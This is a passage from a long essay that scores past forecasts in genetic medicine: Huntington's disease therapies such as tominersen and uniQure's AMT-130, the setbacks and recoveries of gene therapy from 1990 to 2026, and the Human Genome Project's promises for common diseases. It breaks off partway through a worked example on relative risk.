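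The Huntington's forecasts are harder to judge than Robert Beall's "a few years" for cystic fibrosis, because Penney's "may" and the society's "long term" can't be proven wrong. The one firm prediction, that there would be an accurate test, came true almost at once. Since the mid-1980s, people at risk had been able to take a test based on the marker, but it needed blood from both sick and healthy relatives and was wrong about one time in twenty. Once the gene was found, a laboratory needed only the person's own blood.

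Before the marker test existed, 70% of people at risk said they would take one, but only about 13% had done so by 1993, according to Discover. A counsellor quoted in the Los Angeles Times put the share at 17% and explained that the diagnosis "can be very crushing". Wexler and her sister decided against taking the test. In an interview for *Haunted by a Gene* (Grady, 2020), Wexler revealed that she had inherited the disease and said that researchers were still trying to find a cure.

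### Why the cause did not dictate a treatment

The mutation lengthens a run of repeated CAG bases near the start of the gene. CAG codes for the amino acid glutamine. In the families studied in 1993, healthy people had 11 to 34 repeats and patients had 37 to 86. The patients with the most repeats fell ill youngest, one of them at age two. The extra repeats give the protein, which the researchers named huntingtin, an abnormally long run of glutamines.

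Nobody had seen this protein before, and Marcy MacDonald, who had sequenced the gene in Gusella's laboratory, said in The Independent's *Scientists discover gene for Huntington's chorea* that the discovery was "like opening a door into a room we've never seen before". Huntington's researchers had no test to show whether a treatment had corrected a cell, whereas cystic fibrosis researchers could measure chloride. In 2001 two laboratories at Johns Hopkins reported that they had found how the protein kills cells and had corrected the fault in cultured cells. Scientific American's *Researchers Find Huntington's Fatal Flaw* said the work could "eventually" lead to drugs, but it has not yet led to an approved one.

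Adding a healthy gene would not help with a dominant disease like this one, so the obvious approach is to make cells produce less of the harmful form of the protein huntingtin. But cells also use the normal form, and mice bred without any huntingtin die before birth. Most lowering methods reduce both forms, and nobody knew how much normal huntingtin an adult brain could safely lose.

The location of the damage also makes the disease hard to treat. Rosser (2021), in *Huntington's Disease Gene Hunters*, notes that many tissues make huntingtin, but the main harm is in particular regions of the brain. The worst affected is the striatum, which lies deep in the brain and helps control movement. Few drugs pass easily from the blood into the brain, and a drug injected into the fluid around the brain has to soak through a lot of tissue to reach the striatum. Treatment also has to start early because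 it can't bring back dead cells.

Finally, patients decline slowly and at different speeds, which makes trials long and their results noisy. Doctors commonly use the Total Functional Capacity scale, which scores a person's ability to work, handle money, do housework and look after themselves, from 13 down to 0. In one large group of untreated early-stage patients, scores fell by an average of 0.82 points over three years. A drug that halved this decline would produce a difference of about 0.4 points after three years, and researchers would have to detect it among patients who vary by much more than that.

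### Tominersen: the protein fell and patients did not improve

The first drug aimed at the gene was tominersen, which Ionis Pharmaceuticals developed and Roche later took over. It is an antisense drug, a short synthetic strand that pairs with huntingtin RNA and causes the cell to destroy that RNA. Doctors inject it into the fluid around the spinal cord. In the first trial, led by Tabrizi, patients began receiving the drug in 2015, 22 years after the gene's discovery. The results were published in 2019.

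*Targeting Huntingtin Expression in Patients with Huntington's Disease* (Tabrizi et al., 2019) reported encouraging results from the first trial, in which 34 patients received four monthly injections of the drug at one of five doses and 12 received a placebo. At the two highest doses, the altered protein in the patients' spinal fluid fell by about 40%, and the drug caused no serious side effects. The trial was too short and too small to show whether anyone's disease had slowed. Roche nevertheless went straight to a phase 3 trial with 791 patients. A third received the drug every 8 weeks, a third every 16 weeks and a third a placebo, for about two years.

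In March 2021 Roche stopped the injections early, after an independent committee that could see who was receiving what concluded that the possible benefits no longer justified the risks. Patients treated every 16 weeks were doing no better than those on placebo, and those treated every 8 weeks were doing worse. The fluid-filled spaces in the brain had also grown more in the 8-week group.

Tominersen lowered huntingtin as intended, but the protein level is a surrogate endpoint, and here it wrongly suggested that patients would benefit. The drug may have irritated the brain, patients may have needed the normal huntingtin they lost, too little of the drug may have reached the striatum, or treatment may have started too late. The trial could not distinguish between these explanations, so it did not refute the idea of treating the disease by lowering huntingtin.

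Roche then looked back through the data and found hints that the less frequent injections had helped younger patients with milder disease. Such hints are weak evidence, because anyone who divides a failed trial into enough subgroups will find one that did well by luck. Roche rightly treated them as a reason for another trial, and in 2023 it started a phase 2 trial with about 300 such patients. In 2025 it continued the trial with only the higher of the two doses.

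Another company, Wave Life Sciences, had tried to spare the normal protein. Its two drugs targeted small, harmless DNA differences that mark the altered copy of the gene in some patients. Wave dropped both drugs a week after Roche stopped its trial, because they had not clearly lowered the altered protein. Researchers had identified the gene in 1993, but 28 years later they still had no drug that acted only on its harmful version.

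### AMT-130: one operation and a borrowed control group

The Dutch-American company uniQure is trying to solve the delivery problem with surgery. In its treatment, AMT-130, surgeons inject a harmless adeno-associated virus directly into the striatum. The virus carries genetic instructions that stop cells from turning huntingtin RNA into protein. Like tominersen, AMT-130 lowers both forms of huntingtin. But a single operation is meant to last for life, so doctors cannot withdraw the treatment if it turns out to do harm, whereas Roche could stop giving tominersen. *The Other Shoe Drops*, an article on HDBuzz, a news site that scientists write for Huntington's families, reported that the first patients had received AMT-130 by early 2021.

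At first, the trial had a proper control group of patients who had sham surgery, in which surgeons delivered no drug. HDBuzz's *AMT-130 at Four Years* explains that many of them could receive the real treatment after a year. That was fair to people with a fatal disease, but a year is too short to see much decline. For the longer comparison, uniQure used an external control group, which consists of patients outside the trial whose records stand in for those of a placebo group.

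The records came from Enroll-HD, a study that follows people with Huntington's without treating them. uniQure used propensity score matching, in which statisticians use recorded facts, such as age or test scores, to estimate how likely each person would have been to end up in the treated group. They then compare treated patients with untreated ones who had similar estimated probabilities. If the records contain everything that affects both who gets treated and how fast they decline, the comparison can be nearly as good as a randomised one.

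Treated patients and the registry patients they are compared with rarely differ only in the treatment. People who volunteer for experimental brain surgery may be fitter, more determined or better supported than others with the same test scores. They also know that they have had the operation, and hope can influence how they perform on tests and describe their daily lives. Patients also join and leave registries, so those still attending after four years may not be typical. In a randomised trial with a placebo, random assignment deals with the first problem and blinding with the second. Patients drop out of these trials too, but researchers can see how many leave each group.

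In September 2025 uniQure announced results for 12 patients who had received the high dose three years earlier. The company calculated that their disease had progressed 75% more slowly than in the controls on the trial's main measure, cUHDRS, a scale that combines movement, thinking and daily function. The BBC's headline was "Huntington's disease successfully treated for first time". uniQure (2026) published an updated three-year analysis and the first four-year results on 29 September 2026. The table shows the average change in cUHDRS since treatment, where a larger fall means the disease has progressed further.

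| Analysis | High-dose patients | Change, treated | Change, controls | Estimated slowing | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years, reported September 2025 | 12 | −0.38 | −1.52 | 75% | 0.003 |
| Three years, reported September 2026 | 15 | −0.28 | −1.39 | 80% | 0.005 |
| Four years, reported September 2026 | 12 | −0.90 | −1.61 | 44% | 0.144 |

The "slowing" is the share of the controls' decline that treated patients avoided, which at four years is 1 − (0.90 ÷ 1.61), or 44%. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the treatment did nothing and the comparison were otherwise fair. At four years it was about one in seven, and researchers usually want less than one in twenty. A rough 95% range for the true effect, calculated from that p-value, runs from a decline about 15% faster than without treatment to no decline at all.

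### How both headlines could be right

uniQure headed its announcement "Continued Slowing of Disease Progression". News readers met the same results that day as Reuters' *UniQure’s Huntington’s therapy fails to significantly slow disease progression, shares plunge*. The two headlines don't contradict each other. The best estimate was still a large benefit, but 12 patients were too few to rule out no benefit. Investors took the pessimistic view, and the company lost about a billion dollars in market value in a day, according to Bell (2026), in *UniQure tumbles with latest data for Huntington’s gene therapy*.

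uniQure blamed the control group for the weaker result. By the fourth year, 53% of the data for the matched controls were missing, and the patients who had stopped attending had been declining faster than those who stayed. This would make the remaining controls look healthier than untreated patients as a whole, hiding part of the benefit. When the company went back to the older version of the registry, the estimate rose to about 54% and the p-value fell to 0.041, just under the usual 0.05 threshold.

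This explanation is plausible, but it is also the best reason for doubt, because the result for the same 12 patients is significant with one version of the registry and not with the other, and uniQure ran the more favourable comparison after seeing the less favourable one. If the 12 patients in the first report are the 12 followed for four years, as the numbers suggest, they lost 0.38 of a point in the first three years and about 0.52 in the fourth year alone. Missing controls can't explain that faster decline. The effect may be wearing off, or a few patients may have had a bad year, which is enough to move an average of 12.

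Other results are more encouraging. On Total Functional Capacity, treated patients declined 61% more slowly than controls over four years, with a p-value of 0.008. uniQure calls that p-value "nominal", meaning it was not adjusted for the number of outcomes the company tested. Neurofilament light, a protein that leaks from damaged nerve cells, normally rises as the disease advances, but in the high-dose patients it was only 4% above its starting level.

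The comparison between doses is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on the registry. Over four years, the 12 high-dose patients lost 0.91 points on cUHDRS and the 12 low-dose patients lost 1.94. Both groups had brain surgery and reason to hope. The low-dose patients also declined more than the high-dose group's controls, who lost 1.61 points. That fits uniQure's view that the controls looked too healthy, but it would also fit some harm from the surgery or the low dose. With only 12 patients in each group, chance could explain much of the gap between doses. Overall, the evidence makes it more likely than not that the treatment slows the disease, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

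Five high-dose patients had serious inflammation of the brain or spinal cord that doctors attributed to the treatment, and all recovered. uniQure paused the surgery for part of 2022 after three patients went to hospital, according to Nexithon Technologies' *uniQure's Huntington's Gene Therapy Reaches the FDA on a Missed Endpoint* (2026).

### The FDA changes its mind

Before the three-year results, uniQure understood that the FDA would accept a comparison with an external control group. In late 2025, after the results were out, the company announced that the agency no longer agreed. In March 2026, it said the agency wanted more data. According to Nexithon Technologies, a senior official called AMT-130 a "failed product". Patients' families campaigned for the treatment, and uniQure prepared to apply in Britain as well.

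On 17 June 2026 uniQure reported that the FDA would now accept the three-year data from 12 high-dose patients as the main basis for an application. Boggs, in *Flexibility restored?*, called this "another about-face" by the agency. The change followed the departures of Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, the FDA leaders who had made a single trial the default for ordinary drugs. Bell (2026), in *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA*, reported that some analysts saw their successors as more flexible in certain cases.

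The agency had found the same three-year results from the 12 patients inadequate some months earlier, so the change of leadership probably mattered more than any new evidence about the drug. Even after trial results are available, the date of an approval can depend on who runs the regulator, an uncertainty that no scientist could have included in a forecast in 1993.

uniQure had applied in both the United States and Britain by 2 September, at the end of what Jensen (2026), in *UniQure, after setbacks, seeks FDA approval of Huntington’s gene therapy*, called an unusually turbulent year with US regulators. The US application went in before the disappointing four-year results came out, so it did not include them. On 2 November the FDA accepted it for review and set a target date of 1 May 2027 for a decision. Acceptance means only that the review can begin, as HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision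 date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* stresses, and the agency may first ask a committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence in public.

The company is asking for accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a treatment for a serious disease on early evidence while a further trial checks the benefit. That trial will randomly assign about 200 patients to AMT-130 or standard care in a two-to-one ratio, according to secwatch.observer's *FDA accepts uniQure's Huntington's gene therapy BLA, grants Priority Review* (2026). The main measure will be Total Functional Capacity after three years. Random assignment removes the worst weakness of the registry comparison, although patients will still know whether they have had brain surgery. uniQure planned to start screening patients by the end of 2026, so the three-year result can't arrive before about 2030, 37 years after the discovery of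 the gene. If the FDA approves AMT-130 in May 2027, patients will have to decide whether to have an irreversible operation before that result is known.

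## Gene therapy: early confidence, deaths and slow recovery

Doctors were predicting gene therapy before anyone had found the cystic fibrosis or Huntington's gene. In 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist in Los Angeles, put new genes into the bone marrow of living mice and said that trials in people were three years away. Three months later, he treated two people with fatal blood disorders, against the advice of his university's ethics committee. According to Science History Institute's *Gene Therapy's Dark Ages* (2025), the treatment neither harmed nor helped them, and Cline lost research funding for years. The first approved attempt to treat an inherited disease with gene therapy did not begin until 1990.

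### What a vector has to do

A vector has to carry the new gene into enough of the right cells. Those cells then have to keep making about the right amount of protein without provoking an immune attack or turning cancerous. Some diseases are easier to treat this way than others. Orkin and Motulsky (1995), in *Report and Recommendations of the Panel to Assess the NIH Investment*, explained that skin or muscle cells might be able to treat haemophilia, because the missing clotting protein only has to reach the blood. Sickle-cell disease is harder, because developing red blood cells need precise amounts of haemoglobin.

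Most researchers have delivered genes with one of three kinds of virus, after removing the genes the virus needs to multiply. A retrovirus inserts its genes into the cell's chromosomes (integration), so the cell passes the new gene on whenever it divides. An adenovirus leaves its genes outside the chromosomes, and so does the much smaller adeno-associated virus (AAV) for the most part. AAV is not known to cause disease. By 1994 Richard Jude Samulski and a student, Xiao Xiao, had found that a gene delivered by AAV kept working for the rest of an animal's life. Other scientists were so doubtful that the work was not published until 1996, according to Science News' *How gene therapy overcame high-profile failures*.

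| What the vector must do | Retroviral | Adenoviral | Adeno-associated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the right cells | Early types enter only dividing cells, so doctors usually treat blood cells outside the body | Enters many kinds of cell | Enters liver, eye and nerve cells, among others, but has room only for a short gene |
| Produce the right amount of protein | Cells may stop using the gene once they are back in the body | High at first | Varies with dose and tissue, and doctors cannot adjust it later |
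| Last | Permanent, even when cells divide | Weeks | Years, if the cells do not divide |
| Avoid immune attack | Low risk when doctors treat cells outside the body | High risk | Lower risk, but it rises with the dose |
| Avoid cancer | Can switch on a cancer gene near the place where it integrates | Very low risk | Low risk, because it integrates only occasionally |

Even a gene that reaches the right cell may not work there. In the 1980s Inder Verma's laboratory in California gave mouse cells a gene for a clotting protein. The cells made the protein indefinitely in a dish but stopped as soon as the researchers put them back into mice. In 2006 Verma told MIT Technology Review, for its article *The Glimmering Promise of Gene Therapy*, that nobody really knew why. He said viruses had taken billions of years to adapt to living in people, and "we were hoping to do it in a five-year grant cycle".

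### The 1990 trial

The first approved gene therapy trial for an inherited disease treated a form of severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID), which leaves babies almost defenceless against infection. Patients with this form lack the enzyme adenosine deaminase (ADA), so toxic waste builds up in their T cells, a type of white blood cell, and kills the cells. In 1990 an NIH team that included William French Anderson took T cells from two girls, added a working ADA gene with a retroviral vector and returned the cells. The team repeated this several times.

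Both girls' T-cell counts rose to normal, and ADA activity increased in one of them, according to *Gene therapy on the move*. But both were also receiving injections of the enzyme itself, a drug that had become available while Anderson was planning the trial. The NIH's review committee had approved the trial only on condition that the injections continued. Withholding an effective drug would have endangered the girls, but because they received it, nobody could tell whether the drug or the new gene was keeping them well.

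The enzyme drug the girls were taking probably also weakened the gene therapy. T cells with the new gene can clear their own waste, so without the drug they should outlive the uncorrected cells and gradually replace them. The drug could keep the uncorrected cells alive too.

Anderson nevertheless announced a cure. In September 1994 one of the girls, Ashanthi DeSilva, appeared before a US House committee, whose chairman reportedly called her "living proof that a miracle has occurred". Verma later said that the treatment had never produced any ADA. His claim seems inconsistent with the enzyme activity measured in one girl, but Anderson's was further from the evidence.

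Later trials resolved the question by changing the procedure. An Italian team stopped the enzyme injections and treated blood stem cells, which keep producing new T cells. Patients also received mild chemotherapy to make room in the bone marrow for the treated cells. *Advances of gene therapy for primary immunodeficiencies* reports that most of the first ten patients recovered a working immune system and stayed off the enzyme. European regulators approved the treatment, Strimvelis, in 2016. Anderson's team had picked a disease that gene therapy could treat, but approval came 26 years after their trial.

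### The 1995 review

By June 1995, an NIH committee had approved 106 gene therapy protocols, and 597 people had received new genes. The NIH was spending about $200 million a year on the field. The agency's director, Harold Varmus, doubted the quality of the research and asked Stuart Orkin and Arno Motulsky to lead a review.

Their panel reported in December that no trial had definitively shown that gene therapy helped patients. Few of the trials could have shown it, because most were small experiments without proper controls, and many had delivered the gene to very few cells. No one had yet permanently corrected a genetic disease in an animal treated after birth.

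The panel that accused researchers and their sponsors of overselling their results feared that families would act on the exaggerated claims. People with cystic fibrosis might take less care of their lungs, and couples at risk of having a sick child might count on a cure. The panel also worried that researchers might be missing other treatments. Statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, came from studying how the body controls cholesterol. The panel suspected that scientists might not have discovered them had they been working in 1995, when people saw a new disease gene mainly as a target for gene therapy.

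Some industry researchers objected to the report's tone, according to Brown's *Industry Researchers Decry Tone Of NIH Gene Therapy Panel Report*. In *Time* that year, Ronald Crystal, whose team had treated the first cystic fibrosis patient, defended early trials by saying that "humans are not big mice". The panel largely agreed with him on this point. It wanted trials to continue, partly because the cystic fibrosis trials had shown, as animal experiments had not, how strongly patients' bodies react to adenoviral vectors.

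### A death and five leukaemias

Four years later that reaction killed Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of a liver disease in which ammonia builds up in the blood. He controlled it with a strict diet and more than 30 pills a day. He joined a safety trial at James Wilson's institute at the University of Pennsylvania. He knew the treatment was meant for newborns with the severe form, and his father, Paul, remembers him saying he was doing it "to save the babies."

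The trial's 18 patients received increasing doses of an adenoviral vector. On 13 September 1999 doctors injected the highest dose, 38 trillion virus particles, into the artery that supplies Gelsinger's liver. The virus set off a severe inflammatory reaction, and he died four days later. The autopsy found that the vector had spread to his spleen, lymph nodes and bone marrow.

FDA investigators found that Wilson's team could not prove that any of the volunteers had been eligible. The consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after receiving a stronger version of the treatment. Wilson also held shares in a gene therapy company that helped fund the institute, though not this trial. Paul Gelsinger later said of his decision to support the trial, "I was drawn into the hype."

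The next disaster was leukaemia caused by a treatment that worked. In Paris, Alain Fischer's team treated children with another form of SCID, caused by changes in the *IL2RG* gene. They used a retroviral vector to add the gene to the children's blood stem cells. Nine of 11 children gained almost normal immune systems, according to *Current Advances in Retroviral Gene Therapy*, but four of the nine developed leukaemia three to six years after treatment. A fifth case occurred in a similar British trial. In all, five of the 20 children treated in the two trials developed leukaemia, and one died.

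Integration, the property that makes retroviral vectors last, caused the leukaemias. The vector tends to insert itself near the start of active genes, and each of its ends contains an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that increases the activity of nearby genes. In four of the five children it had inserted itself at *LMO2*, a gene that can drive T cells to multiply, as *Murine Leukemias with Retroviral Insertions at Lmo2 Are Predictive of the Leukemias* describes. A single cancerous cell could cause leukaemia by multiplying until it filled the blood. The British child's leukaemia cells had also acquired other cancer-causing mutations, so the insertion may have been only the first step.

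The vector alone does not explain the leukaemias, because a similar vector in the ADA trials inserted itself in much the same places without causing the same run of cases. *Development and clinical translation of ex vivo gene therapy* suggests that the added gene may also have contributed to the cancers. Scientists had discussed the risk of cancer for years before these trials, but they had no good way to estimate it for a particular gene in a particular disease.

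Most of the children treated in the French trial survived with working immune systems. Without treatment, this form of SCID kills children in their first year. The trial was therefore not simply a failure, and it produced much stronger evidence than the 1990 trial that gene therapy could work.

### The recovery

In February 2000, five months after Gelsinger's death, Theodore Friedmann, one of the field's founders, told a scientific meeting that "we are on the verge of therapeutic efficacy". He pointed to two projects. He was right about Fischer's, whose first successes appeared in print that April. The other, an AAV treatment for haemophilia B that Katherine High was developing in Philadelphia, took much longer. The company running its trial withdrew in 2004 after two of seven patients showed mild signs of liver irritation, and a later version was still in phase 3 in late 2021. US regulators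 approved that version under the name Beqvez in 2024, 24 years after Friedmann's prediction. Pfizer stopped selling it the following year because few patients or doctors wanted it.

Guangping Gao, who worked on AAV throughout this period, called the years after the leukaemia cases a "five-to-10-year dark age". Some laboratories closed, and money raised by parents of sick children kept others open. Samulski avoided the words "gene therapy" and spoke of "biological nanoparticles" instead. The Italian ADA team could enrol only one patient at a time and took eight years to treat the first 14.

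Researchers improved the vectors in the meantime. They built retroviral vectors without the enhancers at their ends and increasingly used lentiviruses, retroviruses that can also enter non-dividing cells. By 2010 Gao, Wilson and others had identified new types of AAV.

The first approvals were for diseases in which delivery was comparatively easy. In 2012, European regulators approved Glybera, an AAV treatment for a rare disorder of fat metabolism. Doctors injected it into leg muscles. With Strimvelis, doctors treat blood stem cells outside the body. Luxturna, which the FDA approved in December 2017 for a form of inherited blindness, is injected into the eye. That year the FDA also approved two cancer treatments that use a patient's own genetically altered immune cells. Counts of gene therapies often include these treatments, but they don't correct an inherited disease.

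In December 2023 the FDA approved Casgevy, the first treatment to use the gene-editing tool CRISPR, for sickle-cell disease. Doctors collect a patient's blood stem cells and cut a stretch of DNA that normally helps switch off fetal haemoglobin, the form that babies make before birth. The edited cells make fetal haemoglobin again, which keeps red blood cells from deforming. In the main trial, 29 of 31 patients went at least a year without a severe attack of pain. Casgevy leaves the sickle-cell mutation untouched and does not add a working gene, which is what researchers in the 1990s had planned to do.

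### Approved treatments in 2026

Regulators are still approving new gene therapies. In September 2026 the FDA approved Fayuvi, a single-dose gene therapy and the first treatment of any kind for Sanfilippo syndrome type A, a fatal childhood disease (pharmaphorum, *Ultragenyx gets FDA nod for first Sanfilippo A gene therapy*, 2026). BioPharma Dive's *Trendline on Gene Therapy* also lists an approved treatment for a form of hearing loss and a successful late-stage trial of a CRISPR drug for a rare swelling disorder.

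Far fewer people have received these treatments than one might expect from the number of approvals. One of the most widely used is Zolgensma, an AAV treatment for spinal muscular atrophy, a disease in which nerve cells in the spinal cord die and muscles weaken, including those used for breathing. More than 6,000 patients have received it since 2019, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Zolgensma Tumors Turn AAV Cancer Risk From Theory Into Evidence* (2026).

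Casgevy has reached far fewer of the people who might benefit. In autumn 2026 The Biotech Times reported quarterly sales of $99 million. At the US list price of $2.2 million, that would pay for about 45 patients, or somewhat more if some buyers paid less. More than 100,000 Americans have sickle-cell disease. Many would not qualify, and others may not want the treatment, because it requires strong chemotherapy and a long hospital stay. Scientific American's *We Need to Ground Truth Assumptions about Gene Therapy* describes Melissa Creary, a health policy researcher with severe sickle-cell disease who studied the treatments closely and was still unsure whether to have one. The same article, from 2021, forecast that more than a million people could be eligible for gene therapy within 15 years. Even if that proves correct by 2036, many of those people may not have been treated.

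Prices have also risen. Zolgensma cost $2.1 million at launch, and Elevidys, for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, costs $3.2 million. Fayuvi's list price is $3.95 million (Adamou, 2026, *Ultragenyx sets $3.95m list price for fatal rare disease therapy*). A single dose can still be good value if it replaces decades of care, but insurers have to pay before anyone knows how long the effect will last. Glybera, priced at about $1 million, had only one paying patient before uniQure let its licence lapse in 2017. The company is now developing AMT-130 for Huntington's disease.

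Safety problems have also continued. Two boys with Duchenne who could no longer walk died of acute liver failure after receiving Elevidys, which also uses an AAV vector. In November 2025 the FDA (2025) added its strongest warning to the label and limited the treatment to patients aged four and over who can still walk. It also required the manufacturer, Sarepta, to monitor 200 patients for liver damage for at least a year. Elevidys sales were falling by July 2026, according to *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (Fidler, 2026).

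A year after the Elevidys warning, the cancer risk of AAV was no longer only theoretical. In November 2026, Novartis disclosed that nine patients treated with its gene therapy Zolgensma had developed tumours. The company had notified regulators of each case but made the public statement only after patient groups began circulating reports (Gardner, 2026, *Novartis reveals cancer cases possibly linked to gene therapy Zolgensma*). In two of the tumours, investigators found the vector's promoter, the switch that turns on the added gene, inserted beside or inside a cancer gene called *GLI1*. The French children had developed leukaemia in much the same way.

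Two confirmed cases among more than 6,000 Zolgensma patients is about one in 3,000, whereas one in four of the children in the early SCID trials developed leukaemia. The true Zolgensma rate could be higher. Investigators had tested only three of the nine tumours, and the cause of the third was still uncertain, according to Newsroom America's *FDA Investigating Serious Risk of Malignancy Linked to Zolgensma Gene Therapy* (2026). Many patients were also treated recently, and the French leukaemias took years to appear. The FDA still judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. That seems reasonable for a disease that can kill infants, but it is harder to justify when the disease is milder or another treatment works.

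### Was the promise false, or only early?

The promise that gene therapy would one day treat some inherited diseases came true. Children who would have died of SCID have grown up with working immune systems, and people with sickle-cell disease have gone years without the attacks that used to put them in hospital.

In 1995 Time wrote that researchers had promised to cure disorders such as cystic fibrosis, muscular dystrophy and sickle-cell disease. In 2026 sickle-cell disease has a treatment that comes close to a cure for the few who receive it. Duchenne, the most common severe muscular dystrophy, has an approved gene therapy, but it isn't a cure and regulators have restricted its use. Cystic fibrosis has no approved gene therapy, and pills now do most of what gene therapy was meant to do. The more popular view in the field is that the early enthusiasts were right that cures would come and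 wrong only about when. Time's list allows a rough test of that view because nobody chose the diseases with hindsight. Two of the three do not yet support it.

The verdict "right but early" is also too easy to defend, because a forecast without a deadline can't be shown to be wrong. Orkin and Motulsky's panel called the long-term potential of gene therapy "extraordinary" but declined to predict when patients would benefit. Unfinished science was only part of the reason for the delay. Gelsinger died in a trial with serious failings, and his death helped set the field back by years.

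A forecaster could have used the panel's observation that transplants of bone marrow and other organs had taken more than two decades of frequent failure to become accepted treatments. Two decades after the 1990 trial was 2010, two years before Glybera and six before Strimvelis. The match could have been luck, and the panel did not offer the comparison as a forecast, but the comparison was a better guide to the date than Friedmann's "on the verge" in 2000.

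## The Human Genome Project: promises for common diseases, scored

The early gene therapy trials mostly concerned rare diseases with a single faulty gene. The Human Genome Project raised hopes for the diseases that most people die of. The United States began this public research programme in 1990 with several other countries, planning to read the entire human genome in 15 years for $3 billion. In 1998 the planners moved the finishing date from 2005 to 2003. Collins, who ran the US genome institute, reported in Global Agenda (2003) that the work was under budget and due to end that April, more than two years ahead of the original plan. It ended that month, although about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive DNA, remained unread until 2022.

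### The promises of June 2000

The best-known promises were made at the White House on 26 June 2000, when President Bill Clinton celebrated a first draft of the genome. The project had sequenced about 85% of it. Clinton said genome science would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases" (White House, *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England (via satellite)*, 2000). He also expected that "in coming years" doctors would cure more and more patients with cancer, diabetes, Parkinson's or Alzheimer's by targeting the genes behind these diseases. Craig Venter, whose company Celera had raced the public project, saw "the potential to reduce the number of cancer deaths to zero" within the lifetimes of those present.

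These claims are nearly impossible to score, because Clinton named no year and Venter spoke only of a potential. "Wisely, the president did not attach timetables to his bold predictions," Collins (2010) wrote in *Has the revolution arrived?*. Clinton's one concrete example held up. Some leukaemia patients were already taking new targeted drugs in trials. One of those drugs, imatinib (Gleevec), won US approval in 2001 and turned a deadly leukaemia into a disease that most patients live with for many years. But researchers had found the chromosome fault behind that leukaemia in 1960, thirty years before the genome project began.

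Collins was more specific at a press briefing less than an hour later, when a reporter asked how soon the big breakthroughs might come. Venter answered that nobody could predict which diseases would see them first. Collins predicted that within ten years "we will have the potential" to offer anyone in the room a chance to learn their genetic risk of common illnesses such as diabetes and heart disease. His larger forecast was "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine", perhaps in "another 15 or 20 years" (White House, *White House Press Briefing*, 2000). The fairer reading of that date is 2015 to 2020, because Collins went on to describe the treatments doctors would use "15 or 20 years from now", though "another" could mean after the first ten years.

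Some specialists expected a longer wait. William Haseltine, who ran the company Human Genome Sciences, told a conference later that year that the discoveries would take a long time to become medicine. "We know 1,000 causes, we maybe know 10 cures," he said, as Coghill reported for BioWorld. At the same conference, Collins hoped that the forecasts for 2020 would turn out too conservative.

Muin Khoury of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention doubted even the forecast of useful risk tests. Writing for the agency's Office of Genomics and Disease Prevention in reply to Collins's 1999 lecture, Khoury explained that researchers had mostly measured the effects of gene variants in families with many sick members. Such families probably share other causes of the disease, which makes a variant look more dangerous than it is. He predicted that the data needed for a sensible policy on risk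 tests would not exist by 2010.

### The search for a few common variants

Collins's forecasts relied on the common disease/common variant hypothesis, which holds that a fairly small number of variants, each common in the population, account for much of the inherited risk of a common disease. In *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*, an article from about the time of the draft, Collins, McKusick and Jegalian reported that researchers expected five to ten genes for diabetes, "and perhaps more". They also thought researchers would begin to find genes for some of the most common illnesses within five to seven years.

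If the hypothesis was right, researchers could catalogue the common variants once and then look for them in everybody, and patients could learn most of what mattered from a handful of tests. There was little evidence for it. Geneticists knew of some common variants with a real effect, such as one in the gene *APOE* that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, but they also knew of rare ones. Theoretical models did not settle the question. *What Can Genome-Wide Association Studies Tell Us about the Genetics* notes that their answers depended heavily on quantities nobody could measure well.

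The hypothesis also implied that a common variant would usually be a weak predictor of disease, which *Genome-Wide Association Studies* explains with an example. If 40% of people carried a variant that reliably caused a disease, about 40% would have it. Few diseases are nearly that common, so a common variant can usually raise the risk only slightly.

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) tests the hypothesis. Researchers read hundreds of thousands of known variants in many people with a disease and many without it, then look for variants that are more frequent in people with the disease. If they test 500,000 variants and accept the ordinary significance threshold of one in twenty, about 25,000 will look significant by chance alone. They therefore usually require a p-value below one in 20 million, which a variant can reach only if its effect is large or the study is very big.

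In 2005 more than 50 British research groups formed the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium to try the method on seven diseases, including coronary heart disease, bipolar disorder and both main types of diabetes. They compared about 2,000 patients with each disease against a shared control group of 3,000. A study of that size could detect common variants that raise the odds of a disease by roughly 50 to 70%, according to *Optimizing the Power of Genome-Wide Association Studies*, but it would miss many with weaker effects.

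In June 2007 the consortium reported 24 places in the genome with a strong statistical link to one of the diseases, as Sturdy (2025) recounts in *The Fortunes of Genomic Medicine*. This was a major success for the method, and *Science* hailed GWAS as the breakthrough of the year. But the effects were modest, and the consortium warned that even its estimates of them were "likely to be inflated". A variant that only just passes a very strict test has probably done so partly by chance. The researchers saw limited potential for predicting who would fall ill.

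Collins and colleagues were therefore right about when the genes would start to turn up but badly wrong about how many there would be. Geneticists have since linked diseases such as diabetes and high blood pressure to thousands of places in the genome, many of which change a person's odds by less than 1%, according to *Precision Medicine in 2030* (Denny and Collins, 2021).

The common variants explained little of the tendency of these diseases to run in families. Hemminki, Försti and Lorenzo Bermejo (2008), in *The ‘Common Disease-Common Variant’ Hypothesis and Familial Risks*, showed that the numbers would fit better if the common variants were only markers for rarer ones with stronger effects. In 2010 Collins expected that over the next five years much of the missing inheritance would "probably turn up" and cheap sequencing would identify rare variants of larger effect.

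UK10K, a British project that ran from 2010 to 2013, looked for them. It analysed the DNA of about 10,000 people, 4,000 from long-running population studies and 6,000 from studies of particular conditions, according to *Managing clinically significant findings in research*. In 2015, five years after Collins's forecast, the researchers reported "no evidence of low-frequency alleles [versions of a variant] with large effects" on the traits they analysed. A project of that size can't rule out much rarer variants, which may matter a great deal to the few families that carry them. But after UK10K there was little reason to expect a short list of genes that strongly raise the risk of common diseases.

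### What a relative risk of 1.2 is good for

A hypothetical example shows why variants with small effects are poor predictors of disease. Suppose half the population carries a variant with a relative risk of 1.2 for a disease, and 10% of non-carriers develop it. Carriers then have a 12% risk. Among 10,000 people, 600 of the 5,000 carriers and 500 of the 5,000 non-carriers will develop the disease.

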